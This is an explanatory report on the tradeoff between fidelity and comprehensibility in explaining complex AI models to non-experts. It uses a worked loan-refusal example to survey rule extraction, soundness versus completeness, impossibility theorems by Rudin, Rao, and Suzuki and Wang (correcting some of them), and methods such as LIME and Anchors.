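# The tradeoff between fidelity and comprehensibility when complex models are explained to non-experts

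## What does it mean to explain a complex model to a non-expert?

Lenders, courts, hospitals and public agencies use computer models to make or guide decisions about people. Most people who receive these decisions or have to act on them cannot examine the model. They get a short explanation instead, such as a sentence in a refusal letter or a list of the factors that counted most. The field of explainable artificial intelligence designs and tests these explanations. One of its oldest problems is that explanations tend to be harder to follow when they match the model's computation more closely. Researchers call this the tradeoff between fidelity and comprehensibility.

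A *non-expert*, or lay user, is someone who must understand or act on a model's output but cannot inspect the model. This has little to do with education, so a judge reading a defendant's risk score and a surgeon reading a prediction of complications are both non-experts.

### What a model is, and why people cannot read a large one

A model is a function from inputs to outputs. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, writes it as ŷ = f(x), where x is a list of facts about a case and ŷ is the predicted answer. Usually, a learning algorithm fits f to past cases with known answers by adjusting numbers called parameters until the outputs come close to those answers.

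Suppose a lender scores each applicant by taking income, subtracting half of debt, and subtracting 10 for every missed payment (all in thousands). Anyone who scores at least 30 gets a loan, except in region 7, where the threshold is 40. The function has four inputs and a yes-or-no output. An applicant in region 7 who earns 50, owes 30 and has never missed a payment scores 50 − 15 = 35, so the lender refuses. The same applicant would get the loan in any other region.

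A person could read this model in a minute. The same holds for a very small neural network, a model built from units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a signal that depends on the total. Craven describes a single unit with five yes-or-no inputs, weighted 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, which switches on when the total exceeds 9. Three rules describe it exactly: the unit is on if inputs one, two and three are on, if one and two are on and five is off, or if one and three are on and five is off. But there are 3ⁿ candidate rules of this kind for n inputs, since each input can appear in a rule as "on", as "off" or not at all. That makes 243 for five inputs and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty.

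One obstacle is size. The networks of 1996 had hundreds or thousands of parameters, while today's language models have many billions. Craven names two more obstacles that would remain even for a patient reader. In a network with several layers, the effect of one input depends on the others and can even reverse, so there may be no general answer to what a higher income does. The units in the middle layers also rarely match a concept that people have a word for. A familiar concept may correspond to a pattern across many units, and each unit may be part of many such patterns. A refused applicant would therefore learn almost nothing from seeing all the parameters.

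A *black-box model* is one whose computation is too complex for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. The loan formula is a black box to the applicant only because it is secret. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a real example of such secrecy, COMPAS, a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending that the company Northpointe held as a trade secret.

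### Who asks for explanations, and why

Engineers want explanations so they can find faults, and scientists hope to learn something new about their data. Non-experts mostly want to decide whether a system deserves trust and to understand its answer in a particular case. Both purposes appear on Craven's list of reasons for wanting readable models.

Some of the cases that Guidotti and colleagues collect show why explanations can matter. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that had no input for ethnicity. The program still marked down women and members of ethnic minorities, using surnames and places of birth. An applicant who knew only the outcome could not discover this. In the United States, a study of 500,000 credit records found that scores from three large credit agencies differed by at least fifty points for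 29% of consumers, a gap that could cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. The survey also cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. On some readings, it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though legal scholars disagreed at the time about how far that right went.

Engineers often explain something other than what people want to know. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) describe a typical exchange in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The decision-makers then ask why one variable outranks another, whether they can trust the data, and how the prediction would change if they acted differently.

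The refused applicant also asks that last question, and answering it requires *difference-makers*, which are factors whose change would have changed the outcome. In the loan case, any one of three changes would have led to approval: an income of 55, a debt of 20, or an address outside region 7. The record of missed payments was not a difference-maker, because it was already clean and any missed payment would only have lowered the score.

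### Where "fidelity" and "comprehensibility" come from

The terms "fidelity" and "comprehensibility" were both in use in the 1990s in research on rule extraction, which aimed to translate a trained neural network into rules that a person could read. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) judged their rules by both measures. Fidelity meant how well the rules mimicked the network. They called comprehensibility ill-defined and approximated it by counting rules and conditions and by looking at whether individual rules made sense. On one task, finding the points in a DNA sequence where surplus material is removed during the making of a protein, the rules gave the same answer as the network on 93% of the training examples. They matched it on about 95% of the examples it got right but only 31% of those it got wrong, so they would have given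 little help to a user trying to understand the network's mistakes.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, applied the same two measures a few years later to decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a predicted answer. Their algorithm, Trepan, needs no access to the network's internals. It submits cases to the network, many of them artificial, records the answers and grows a tree to reproduce them. It first extends the tree where another question is expected to increase agreement with the network the most. The result is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model fitted to imitate a black-box model and shown in its place.

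Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree. With a limit of fifteen questions per tree, fidelity ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on voting records from the US Congress. The trees were also decent predictors. On heart-disease data, the network was correct in 84.5% of cases, the extracted tree in 81.8%, and a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data in 71.0%.

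Craven and Shavlik conceded that comprehensibility is hard to measure and used the size of the tree as a rough stand-in, without having readers use the trees. They let the user change the limit on size because, they noted, only a very large tree would describe the network closely in some domains. A higher limit leaves room for more fidelity but gives the reader more to get through, which is an early form of the tradeoff. The intended reader was an expert rather than a layperson. In his thesis, Craven asks for descriptions that experts in the domain can understand, which for a DNA task means a molecular biologist. In *Rule Extraction* (1999), Craven and Shavlik complained that the technique had had less impact than it should have, although the need for it had grown.

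*Comprehensibility* for readers such as loan applicants and patients is better understood as how well they can follow an explanation and use it correctly than as the number of questions in a decision tree. It therefore varies with the reader and the situation. Guidotti and colleagues observe that someone making a decision during a disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone processing a loan, and that specialists may prefer a larger model to a smaller one.

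*Fidelity* has kept its meaning from the 1990s: how often an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. People easily confuse it with accuracy, which is agreement with the truth. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, separates them formally. Let f_N be the network, f_R the extracted rules and h the correct answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

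When the network makes a mistake, a rule that explains its output cannot be both faithful to the network and accurate. Zhou concludes that someone who wants to understand the network should ask for fidelity and disregard accuracy. That also seems right for an applicant who is refused a loan. If the lender's model makes a mistake, the applicant can contest it only if the explanation reproduces it.

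Unlike a decision tree, a sentence in a letter doesn't produce predictions by itself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes one way around this, which is to show people the input and the explanation, but not the model, and ask them to guess the model's output. The share of correct guesses serves as a measure of fidelity, although it also depends on how well people understood what they read.

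### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

A fidelity score counts disagreements between an explanation and the model but doesn't distinguish between types of disagreement. Towell and Shavlik had already noticed that extracted rules can go wrong by omission as well as by commission. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) turned a similar distinction into two separate scales, which they named after terms from formal logic. In logic, a system of deduction is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. The *soundness* of an explanation is the degree to which everything in it is true of the model ("nothing but the truth"), and its *completeness* is the degree to which it covers everything the model does ("the whole truth").

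Soundness and completeness can vary independently, and the same researchers varied both in an experiment with a music recommender that chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. They varied soundness by giving some participants a description of that method, some a single tree that imitated the 100, and some a tree with just one question. They varied completeness by showing five, ten or all fifteen of the listeners with similar taste whose habits had shaped the recommendations, and by including or leaving out other information, such as an overview of the whole process.

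In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) note that explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree makes the explanation less sound, because it describes a different model. Explaining a model with 10,000 inputs through the ten most telling ones makes the explanation less complete. Such a partial explanation can still be true if it says "these ten inputs counted most", but "the model used these ten inputs" is false because it implies that the model used no others. They advise designers to be sound and complete without overwhelming the reader, which states the difficulty more than it resolves it. Some researchers go further and hold that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

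### Kinds of explanation, and what can be asked of them

A *local explanation* covers one decision, such as this refusal, while a *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as the lender's full rule. A common local form is *feature attribution*, which scores each input's contribution to the output. The refused applicant's scores might be income +50, debt −15, missed payments 0 and region −10. They total 25, below the ordinary threshold of 30. Deducting 10 for region has the same effect as raising the threshold by 10. Language models have made another form common, the *self-explanation*, which is the model's own account, in words, of why it gave its answer.

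Two explanations with equal fidelity can differ in how well they reflect the model's workings. A table listing every decision the lender's model would make, for every possible applicant, would match the model perfectly but reveal nothing about how it makes them. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reports the process by which the model reached its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two, because a judge might rely on an explanation of a risk score that is convincing but wrong about how the model produced the score.

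An *abstraction* is a description in fewer, coarser variables that is meant to match the detailed computation. For example, "The lender compares a score with a regional threshold" uses two variables in place of four. An *idealization* is a deliberate falsehood in a model or explanation that makes something else clear, as when a physics teacher ignores air resistance to show the effect of gravity.

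Researchers use these terms less consistently than these definitions suggest. Jacovi and Goldberg list "fidelity" as one of the names other researchers use for faithfulness, while Kulesza and his co-authors use it to cover both soundness and completeness. Paterakis and colleagues define completeness as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour, which includes much of what soundness means.

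### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender now has to write to the applicant in region 7, who earns 50, owes 30 and scored 35. Here are four things the letter could contain.

- **(A)** "Your income was low for your debt." This is true: with the same debt and an income of 55, the applicant would have reached 40. The sentence leaves out the region.
- **(B)** "Everyone who scores 30 gets a loan." This is true in every region except region 7, where an applicant needs 40.
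- **(C)** "Anyone earning at least 70, with debt of at most 50 and no missed payments, gets a loan." This is true everywhere, since the weakest applicant who fits the description scores 70 − 25 = 45. It covers only some of the people whom the lender would approve, and gives no verdict on someone who earns 50.
- **(D)** "You have not been in your job long enough." The lender's model has no input for time in a job.

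## Must an explanation that a non-expert can follow be wrong?

Explanations (A) and (C) in the lender's letter are both short and true. Yet several researchers have argued that an explanation simple enough for a layperson must be wrong somewhere, and since 2025 some have offered mathematical proofs of this.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong". By an explanation she means a surrogate model. She reasons that if the surrogate gave the same output as the black box for every input, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler surrogate must therefore differ from the black box on some inputs. She considers even 90% agreement inadequate, because a tenth of the explanations would be wrong, and a judge who can't tell which ones has no reason to trust any particular one.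 She concludes that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read directly.

Rudin would not be satisfied even if a surrogate's predictions agreed very closely with the original model's. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in all the data she has worked with, so a surrogate that uses race could match such a model's predictions fairly well. A defendant who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model had used race. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

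Jacovi and Goldberg argue from the pigeonhole principle, by which ten pigeons can't occupy nine holes without sharing. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must differ from the model on some inputs. For example, a yes-or-no model with 20 yes-or-no inputs amounts to a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible tables, far more than there are possible one-page letters explaining them. Many different models must therefore share a letter. If that letter implies an answer for every row, it can be entirely right about at most one of those models.

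Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that for some decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. A list of all hundred with their weights would be useless to the applicant. An explanation that names only the top two would be inaccurate, he argues, because the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on two might have come out differently. He supports the general claim with an argument from data compression. Any decision, together with the model and data behind it, can be encoded as a whole number, and no lossless method can shorten every number, because there are fewer short numbers than long ones. Yampolskiy grants that narrow systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, are fully explainable.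 His claim is mainly about a future superintelligence.

Yampolskiy concludes too much from the compression argument. Some numbers can't be compressed, but it doesn't follow that the number for a particular decision is one of them. He also treats an omission as an error in the mortgage example, although "these two counted most" can be true. He fails to distinguish omission from falsehood elsewhere too. He notes that parents may tell a five-year-old that babies come from a father's seed and a mother's egg, and may tell a younger child about a stork. Both answers leave out the genetics, but the stork story is also false.

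### The shortest program

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) turns the informal argument into a theorem. Rao treats the model f and the explanation g as functions that return an output for every possible input, and measures their simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity* (K), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes the function. A function that returns "yes" for every applicant has a tiny K, however many applicants there are. If a coin toss decides each applicant's answer instead, K is almost always about as large as the full table of answers, because no program can be much shorter than one that contains the table. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a function with a large K but could exceed the K of one as simple as the lender's formula.

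By Rao's *complexity gap theorem*, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

1. Suppose that g gives the same output as f for every input.
2. The shortest program for g, which is K(g) bits long, then also computes f.
3. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, so K(f) cannot exceed K(g).
4. This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is the smaller of the two.

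The theorem makes Rudin's remark precise by showing that a perfect surrogate can't be simpler than the function it reproduces. But it guarantees only that a simpler surrogate will differ from the function on at least one input, which might describe an applicant who will never exist.

An explanation that is rarely wrong can become wrong often when the population changes. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no explanation that simplifies a model stays accurate for every population, because some populations contain more of the cases it gets wrong. Explanation (B), "Everyone who scores 30 gets a loan", fails only for people in region 7 who score at least 30 but less than 40. If 1% of applicants live in region 7 and a third of those score in that range, the explanation fails for about one applicant in 300. If the lender then closes its branches in every other region,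 so that all applicants come from region 7, it fails for one in three, although the model has not changed.

### The cost of being nearly right

A user might happily accept an explanation that is right 90% of the time if it were much shorter. For a table of coin tosses, the saving follows from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression with a tolerated share of errors. Let D be the share of rows that the explanation may get wrong, and let

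H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

For a random yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no inputs, the shortest adequate description then takes about (1 − H(D)) × 2ⁿ bits.

The formula comes from counting. A table with n inputs has N = 2ⁿ rows, so there are 2^N possible tables. One explanation can be right on a share 1 − D of the rows for at most 2^(H(D)N) of them. Covering nearly all the tables therefore takes about 2^((1 − H(D))N) different explanations, and telling that many apart takes (1 − H(D))N bits. The results for 20 inputs are below. The last column gives the number of bits needed by a cruder method, which copies part of the table and answers "no" everywhere else.

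| Share of inputs right | Shortest possible description | Copy part, guess the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,048,576 bits | 1,048,576 bits |
| 90% | about 557,000 bits | about 839,000 bits |
| 75% | about 198,000 bits | about 524,000 bits |
| 50% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Allowing an explanation to be wrong on 10% of inputs nearly halves its length. But even a version that is right on only 75% of inputs, when random guessing would be right on 50%, is still far too long for a human reader. For comparison, the world record for memorizing digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

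Rao states a theorem of this kind, but it cannot be right as printed. It holds that for almost every random function of n inputs, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations. With 20 inputs, the limit is about 1,048,556 bits. A program of that length could copy the first 1,000,000 rows of the function's truth table, answer "no" for the remaining 48,576, and still have more than 48,000 bits for the instructions that look up a row. It would be wrong on at most 4.6% of the input combinations.

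The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao multiplies the number of programs of up to k bits, which is less than 2 to the power of k + 1, by the chance that any one of them is right on three-quarters of the inputs, which is at most 2 to the power of −0.18 × 2ⁿ. Rao takes the product to be negligible, but it is negligible only while k stays below roughly 0.18 × 2ⁿ. A sharper estimate of the same chance gives the corrected theorem: with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every explanation of at most

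(1 − H(¼)) × 2ⁿ − n − 1 bits

is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Since 1 − H(¼) is about 0.189, the limit for 20 inputs falls from over a million bits to about 198,000, as in the table. Random functions remain impossible to explain briefly, so Rao's qualitative point survives.

It is less clear whether this applies to real models. A learning algorithm could learn nothing from a table of coin tosses, because the known rows give no information about the others. A model that predicts new cases well must contain regularities, which a short description can use. But the model may also have picked up pointless quirks during training, and a perfect explanation would have to reproduce them too.

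Rao also considers models that output a number, such as a risk score, that changes gradually as the input changes. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. According to Rao, any k-bit explanation of such a function with d input variables must be off somewhere by at least about L × 2^(−k/d). This bound fails for a model that gives everybody the same simple score, because that model is L-Lipschitz for every L and one line describes it without error. The proof treats L, the maximum rate at which the output can change, as if it were also the minimum.

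At best, then, the bound holds for the hardest functions in the class, and for those it is far too weak. For ten inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 1 and an error that always stays below 0.1, Rao's formula gives a minimum of about 33 bits, give or take a constant, while a direct count gives nearly ten million. The count divides the space of inputs into 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cubes and lets the output in the middle of each cube rise or dip by 0.1. No single explanation can fit two of the resulting functions to within that error, so the hardest of them needs about one bit per cube. Rao's broader claim, that the length of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, is therefore correct for the worst cases, even though the printed proof of the lower bound doesn't establish it.

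### When the answer is a page of text

A loan model answers yes or no, but a language model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, partly at random. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that, for systems including language models, four conditions cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret it.

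They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute, to any precision, the probability of every answer the model might give. This definition concerns outputs, so it is closer to what this report calls perfect fidelity than to faithfulness, though their framework allows the model's internal states to count as part of its output. Because interpretability is hard to define, they substitute shortness, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for it. They point out that a model's own parameters are a completely faithful explanation that nobody can read. They estimate that a person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion parameters, which is small for 2026, contains 16 billion bits in a standard format.

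Performance enters as *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm is 3 bits. The complexity of the task is C(Y | X), the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer Y when it receives the question X. In words, the average log-perplexity plus the average length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the average complexity of the right answers, up to logarithmic terms and a constant. In symbols,

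E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c.

Here E is the average over questions and right answers, Q(Y | X) is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and ℓ is the length in bits of the explanation for question X. The constant c is the same for all models and questions.

The proof builds a program that produces the right answer, Y, from X, using a fixed decoder, the explanation, and a short code. The decoder uses the explanation to compute the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. The code then identifies the right one in about −log Q(Y | X) bits, because likely answers get short codes. The extra logarithmic term is the number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins. The total length of the three parts can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces Y from X.

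Suppose the shortest program that can produce the right answer from a certain question is 10,000 bits long, and the model's log-perplexity on that answer is 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to that question then needs about 8,000 bits, or roughly 250 English words.

That is not very long. A program can always contain the right answer and print it, so C(Y | X) never exceeds the length of the answer by more than a constant, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. For a yes-or-no model it requires nothing, because "print yes" and "print no" are both tiny programs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an explanation short enough to follow for the refused applicant or for a user who asks a chatbot for a paragraph. It matters most for long outputs such as images or whole documents. A complete explanation of a real chatbot's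 behaviour may well be far longer than any of its answers, but that doesn't follow from the inequality.

Suzuki and Wang distinguish C(Y | X) from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the right answer is. If entropy replaced C(Y | X), the inequality would no longer constrain the explanation, since the log-perplexity alone is at least as large as the entropy. The bound does constrain the explanation when the right answers are fixed but have no pattern, as when a question asks for a particular long list of serial numbers. A model that recites the list correctly must contain it, and so must a complete explanation of the model.

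They also show that measuring the complexity of the true probabilities would not work. They construct a case where the truth is as complex as one likes, yet a simple model with a short explanation comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance, because the model differs from the truth only slightly, on two obscure outputs. So a simple model can sometimes do nearly as well as possible even when the world is complex.

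### Wrong or incomplete

Both theorems concern explanations that reproduce everything the model does. Rao's g returns an output for every input, and Suzuki and Wang's explanation fixes the probability of every answer. Explanation (C) is short and true, but it covers only people with high incomes, limited debt and no missed payments, all of whom get a loan.

A short explanation of a complex model must either be wrong about some cases (unsound) or leave some out (incomplete). The proofs don't show that it must be unsound. The pigeonhole argument doesn't show this either, because thousands of different lending models could share explanation (C), and it would be true of all of them. A shared explanation causes errors only if it is supposed to settle every case.

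Rudin's objection to 90% agreement also weakens once an explanation states its own limits. A judge who doesn't know which tenth of the explanations is wrong can't use any of them, but (C) tells its readers whom it covers. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend something similar. They consider it unproductive to keep showing that one explanation method after another fails on some input, and ask instead for graded measures, which might show that a method is faithful enough for certain tasks, for a neighbourhood of similar inputs, or for a single decision. (Another reply to Rudin accepts the falsehood and defends it as an idealization.)

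An explanation can be true but worthless, such as "Your score depended on your application." *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines what would stop an explanation method from producing such trivialities. Rudin gives an example using *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that a network attends to. For one photograph, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Both maps might be accurate, but they would not show why the network chose one label over the other.

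How much a short, true explanation can cover depends on how regular the model is. The coin-toss table has 20 inputs and no patterns, so each row takes a bit to describe. Counting shows that an error-free explanation of k bits can almost never cover more than about k + 20 of its rows. A 50-word letter holds about 1,600 bits, so at best it could cover about 1,620 of the 1,048,576 rows, or 0.15%. For the lender's formula, by contrast, one sentence covers everybody outside region 7 and a second covers everybody in it.

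*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* offers a similar conjecture that a model with a useful local explanation for every case must already be simple. The conjecture is informal but seems plausible, and it still allows a complex model to have useful explanations for many cases, though not all. A lender's model, for example, could be erratic for borderline applicants but quite predictable for people with high incomes and no debt.

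One popular form of explanation ranks a model's inputs by importance. When some inputs move together, as income and rent might, two equally good models can rely on different members of the pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful, stable across such models and complete all at once. Leaving some pairs unranked avoids the conflict. Someone who reports that income and rent together mattered more than age, without ranking income against rent, omits some detail but says nothing false.

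### Large networks, simple functions and single decisions

A network with billions of parameters can compute something simple, though people often assume otherwise. Complexity in Rao's theorem is a property of the function, not of the parameter count. An engineer could train an enormous network on the lender's past decisions until it reproduced the lender's formula exactly. K would still be small, and two sentences would explain the network's outputs perfectly, although they might not describe how it arrived at them. Suzuki and Wang's figure of 16 billion bits is also only an upper limit on the complexity of a billion-parameter model.

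Nobody can close this gap by calculation, because no general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short description of a function shows that it is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex. Suzuki and Wang admit this about their own measure. They think good text generation is complex because nobody achieved it before large language models. That is decent evidence but not proof, and it applies much more to language than to lending or medical risk scores with a dozen inputs.

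Kolmogorov complexity can also mislead in the other direction, because a short explanation can be exact and still be incomprehensible. A few lines of code can generate as many digits of pi as anyone wants, but a person who reads them can't tell what the thousandth digit is without a great deal of work. A cipher may fit on a page and still be impossible to run in one's head. The theorems don't account for this obstacle because they concern the length of a description, not the time a computation takes.

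A local explanation, which covers a single decision, can be both short and correct however complex the model is. Suppose a model that approves or refuses applications has 20 yes-or-no inputs and is as complex as possible, so that a full description takes about a million bits. A refused applicant may only want to know which single changes would have led to approval. There are 20 possible changes, so a complete and correct answer lists at most 20 items. The list grows if the applicant also asks about combinations, since there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples.

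Rao proves that local explanations are on average at least as accurate as global ones of the same length. Rao also claims that they are much shorter for gradually changing models, because their length grows only with the logarithm of L × r / δ, where L is the maximum rate at which the output changes, r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the permitted error. The proof works only if r is at most δ / L. The output can't change by more than δ within a neighbourhood that small, so a single number describes it well enough, as in "applicants almost identical to you also score about 35". In a larger neighbourhood, Rao's program would have to look up a different value for each part, and the proof doesn't count the length needed to store those values. Local explanations are often much shorter, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it for neighbourhoods large enough to interest an applicant.

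Another of Rao's results is more encouraging, because real cases rarely fill the whole space of possible inputs. If a model has 1,000 inputs but the actual data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the size of an explanation that only needs to be right for realistic cases grows with an exponent of ten instead of 1,000. The cases where an explanation fails may be unrealistic ones, such as an applicant with no income and a mortgage of ten million.

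### What the law can ask for

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Governments would have to limit how complex models may be, tolerate some error in explanations, or give up on people understanding them.

The proof depends on how error is measured. Rao uses the largest disagreement between the explanation and the model on any input. For a yes-or-no model, this error is zero if the explanation always matches the model and the maximum if it fails even once. An explanation that is right for 1,048,575 inputs out of 1,048,576 therefore scores as badly as one that is always wrong, though most regulators would call the first explanation's error negligible. Rao adds that the error becomes substantial as the model outgrows human understanding, but the theorem behind this step gives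 a minimum error that doesn't rise as that gap widens. The trilemma holds for regulators who insist on explanations that match the model everywhere, but remains unproved for those who care about average error.

Few laws seem to require an explanation to match the model perfectly. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may contradict itself, because it requires high-risk systems to stay accurate while being transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But a user can interpret one output without a formula that predicts all the other outputs. Rao's criticism applies better to a rule that demands "full explainability" without specifying an acceptable error.

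These papers give milder practical advice than their theorems might suggest. Suzuki and Wang recommend that researchers explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application instead of seeking complete explanations, and that regulators plan on explanations remaining incomplete. They note an exception for cases where a surrogate performs well enough that an organisation can use it to make the decisions, because its explanation is then exact. Rao proposes stricter error limits for riskier uses and a separate standard for each purpose of explanation, with its own range of relevant inputs and its own tolerance. For the applicant in region 7, the relevant inputs are their own circumstances and the changes they could realistically make. "With a debt of 20 instead of 30, you would have got the loan" meets that standard without error.

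## How much is lost when an explanation is shortened, and can a readable model avoid the loss?

The theorems on unavoidable error guarantee only that a simplified copy of a model will go wrong somewhere. How often it goes wrong depends on the model, the length of the copy and how the copy was fitted, and can only be found by measurement.

### How LIME puts a price on length

One of the best-known methods for explaining single decisions is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It fits a small surrogate to a model's behaviour around one case:

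1. Describe the case x in features that a person would recognise, such as the words in an email.
2. Make several thousand variants of x by removing features at random, and record the output of the black box f for each.
3. Weight each variant z by its closeness to x.
4. Fit a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to those outputs.

LIME looks for the g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))².

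L is the local error. The weight πₓ(z) is 1 for x itself and shrinks towards 0 as variants get less similar, so errors on variants similar to the applicant count more than errors on dissimilar ones. Ω penalizes complexity, such as the number of features in the sum or the depth of a tree. Without it, the surrogate could grow until it was as hard to read as the model.

In their experiments, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin use a penalty that is zero for up to K features and infinite beyond that. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) formulates the general goal with a more gradual penalty, which grows by a fixed amount, λ, for each unit of length. Rudin trains readable models with the same kind of formula, using λ to weigh error against length. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point.

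Suppose region 7 holds 10% of the lender's applicants, and 30% of those score at least 30 but less than 40. Explanation (B), "Everyone who scores 30 gets a loan", is then wrong about 3% of all applicants. Adding a second rule that gives region 7's threshold of 40 removes the error. With λ at 0.01, (B) totals 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 and the two-rule version totals 0.02, so the second rule stays in. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 0.08 and 0.10, so the second rule drops out. The two versions tie when λ is 0.03. The formula doesn't determine the right λ. Somebody has to decide how much error an extra rule must remove to be included, and applicants rarely have a say.

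The features LIME uses also limit what it can explain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME explains images by highlighting patches, and no patch accounts for the colour of the whole picture. LIME's weighted sum may also fit badly if the model's output bends sharply near the input being explained.

LIME can also be wrong about x itself, because it minimizes the average error over x's neighbours. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce the prediction it is supposed to explain. Their method requires the explanation to match the model's prediction at x, so that g(x) = f(x), and allows at most k features. In one of their examples, a borrower pays 8% interest, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio took off 3 percentage points while a short credit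 history added 11.

Koriche and colleagues also consider how people use such an explanation. Someone who reads that an applicant got a loan because of a good income and low debts will expect the same for others with both. In their illustration, a strict guarantee of approval might take six conditions, while two conditions might leave 2% of the matching applicants refused. They prove that the error among matching cases is at most 1/(1 − p)ᵏ times the average error, where k is the number of conditions and p is the chance that a comparison case differs from the applicant on any one yes-or-no feature. If p is one half and k is five, only about one comparison case in 32 matches on all five conditions. All the errors could be among those matches, so the error rate there could be 32 times the average. If p is 5%, it could be only about 1.3 times the average. A low average error is therefore much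 stronger evidence of a low error among matching cases when the comparison cases closely resemble the applicant.

### Rules that state where they apply

Readers can't tell from a LIME explanation how far from the input x it holds. For the review "This movie is not bad", LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight, and a reader who applied that to other sentences would soon mispredict the model's output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes rules with explicit conditions to address this problem. The anchor for this review is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model almost always predicts a positive opinion.

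Two numbers describe an anchor A. Its *precision* is the share of cases meeting its conditions for which the model gives the same output as for x. Its *coverage* is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. The algorithm looks for the rule that

maximizes cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is the required precision (0.95 in the experiments) and δ is a small allowance for bad luck in sampling. It starts from an empty rule, which covers everybody, and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates and testing them on fresh cases.

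An anchor for the applicant in region 7 could be the rule "The lender refuses anyone in region 7 who earns at most 50 and owes at least 30." Its precision is 100%, because nobody who meets its conditions can score above 35. The method sets a minimum for soundness but none for completeness.

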